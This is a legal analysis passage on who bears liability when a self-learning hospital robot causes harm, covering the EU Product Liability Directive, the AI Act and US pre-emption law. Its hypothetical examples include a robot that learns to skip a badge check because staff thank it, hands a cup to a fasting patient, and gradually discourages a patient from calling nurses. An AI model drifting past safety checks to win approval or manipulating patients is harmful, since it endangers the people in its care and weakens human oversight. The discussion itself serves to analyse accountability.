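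In the EU, the manufacturer is most likely to be held responsible for harm caused by a machine that keeps learning. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

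A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. This defence would help the maker of a robot that learned harmful behaviour months after sale. The directive removes it where the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. Makers will probably dispute "control" when a robot learned from one hospital's patients, on that hospital's network, with no update from the maker. The better reading is that a maker who built in the learning and set its limits still controls it, but courts have not yet decided the question.

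The patient will also have trouble proving the claim, because the robot may have changed again by the time of the trial, and an expert can't easily tell from millions of weights why it offered the cup. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules are less useful if nobody kept the version that caused the harm, so the saved versions and logs that an update gate needs would be just as valuable in court.

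The hospital would probably be liable in negligence if the fasting list was out of date, if it ignored earlier near misses or if it put the robot on a ward that the instructions excluded. If its technicians retrain the robot outside the maker's limits and the change amounts to a substantial modification, the hospital also becomes the manufacturer under the machinery rules. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, and the Omnibus obliges the original provider to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes.

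Everyday teaching is harder to classify. A nurse who thanks the robot for skipping a badge check changes its behaviour, but she hasn't modified a product in any ordinary sense. It would be unfair to hold her personally responsible unless she knew her thanks would train the robot and could see the effect. Employers are usually liable for what their staff do at work, so a claim would more likely be against the hospital. The hospital could reply that the maker should never have let a user's thanks override a badge check, and this seems the stronger argument.

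The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse supervising a robot while caring for eleven other patients can stop it with a button, but she can't realistically notice that it has become 2% more willing to hand over a cup. If the law treats her presence as the main safeguard, she may get the blame for a change that only a test could have revealed.

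American law is less uniform, because liability depends mainly on state law and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. For medical devices, the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. It is unclear how far that protection would extend to changes a device later made to itself under an authorised plan, because the FDA would have reviewed the limits and tests but not the version that hurt the patient.

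Some harms fall outside these rules. If staff notice the empty cup in time and postpone the operation, the patient loses a day and perhaps some trust in the hospital, but he has no injury to claim for under the EU directive. The same is true of a patient whom the robot has gradually discouraged from calling the nurses. He may be worse off without any physical or medically recognised psychological harm, and he may not know that anything has changed.
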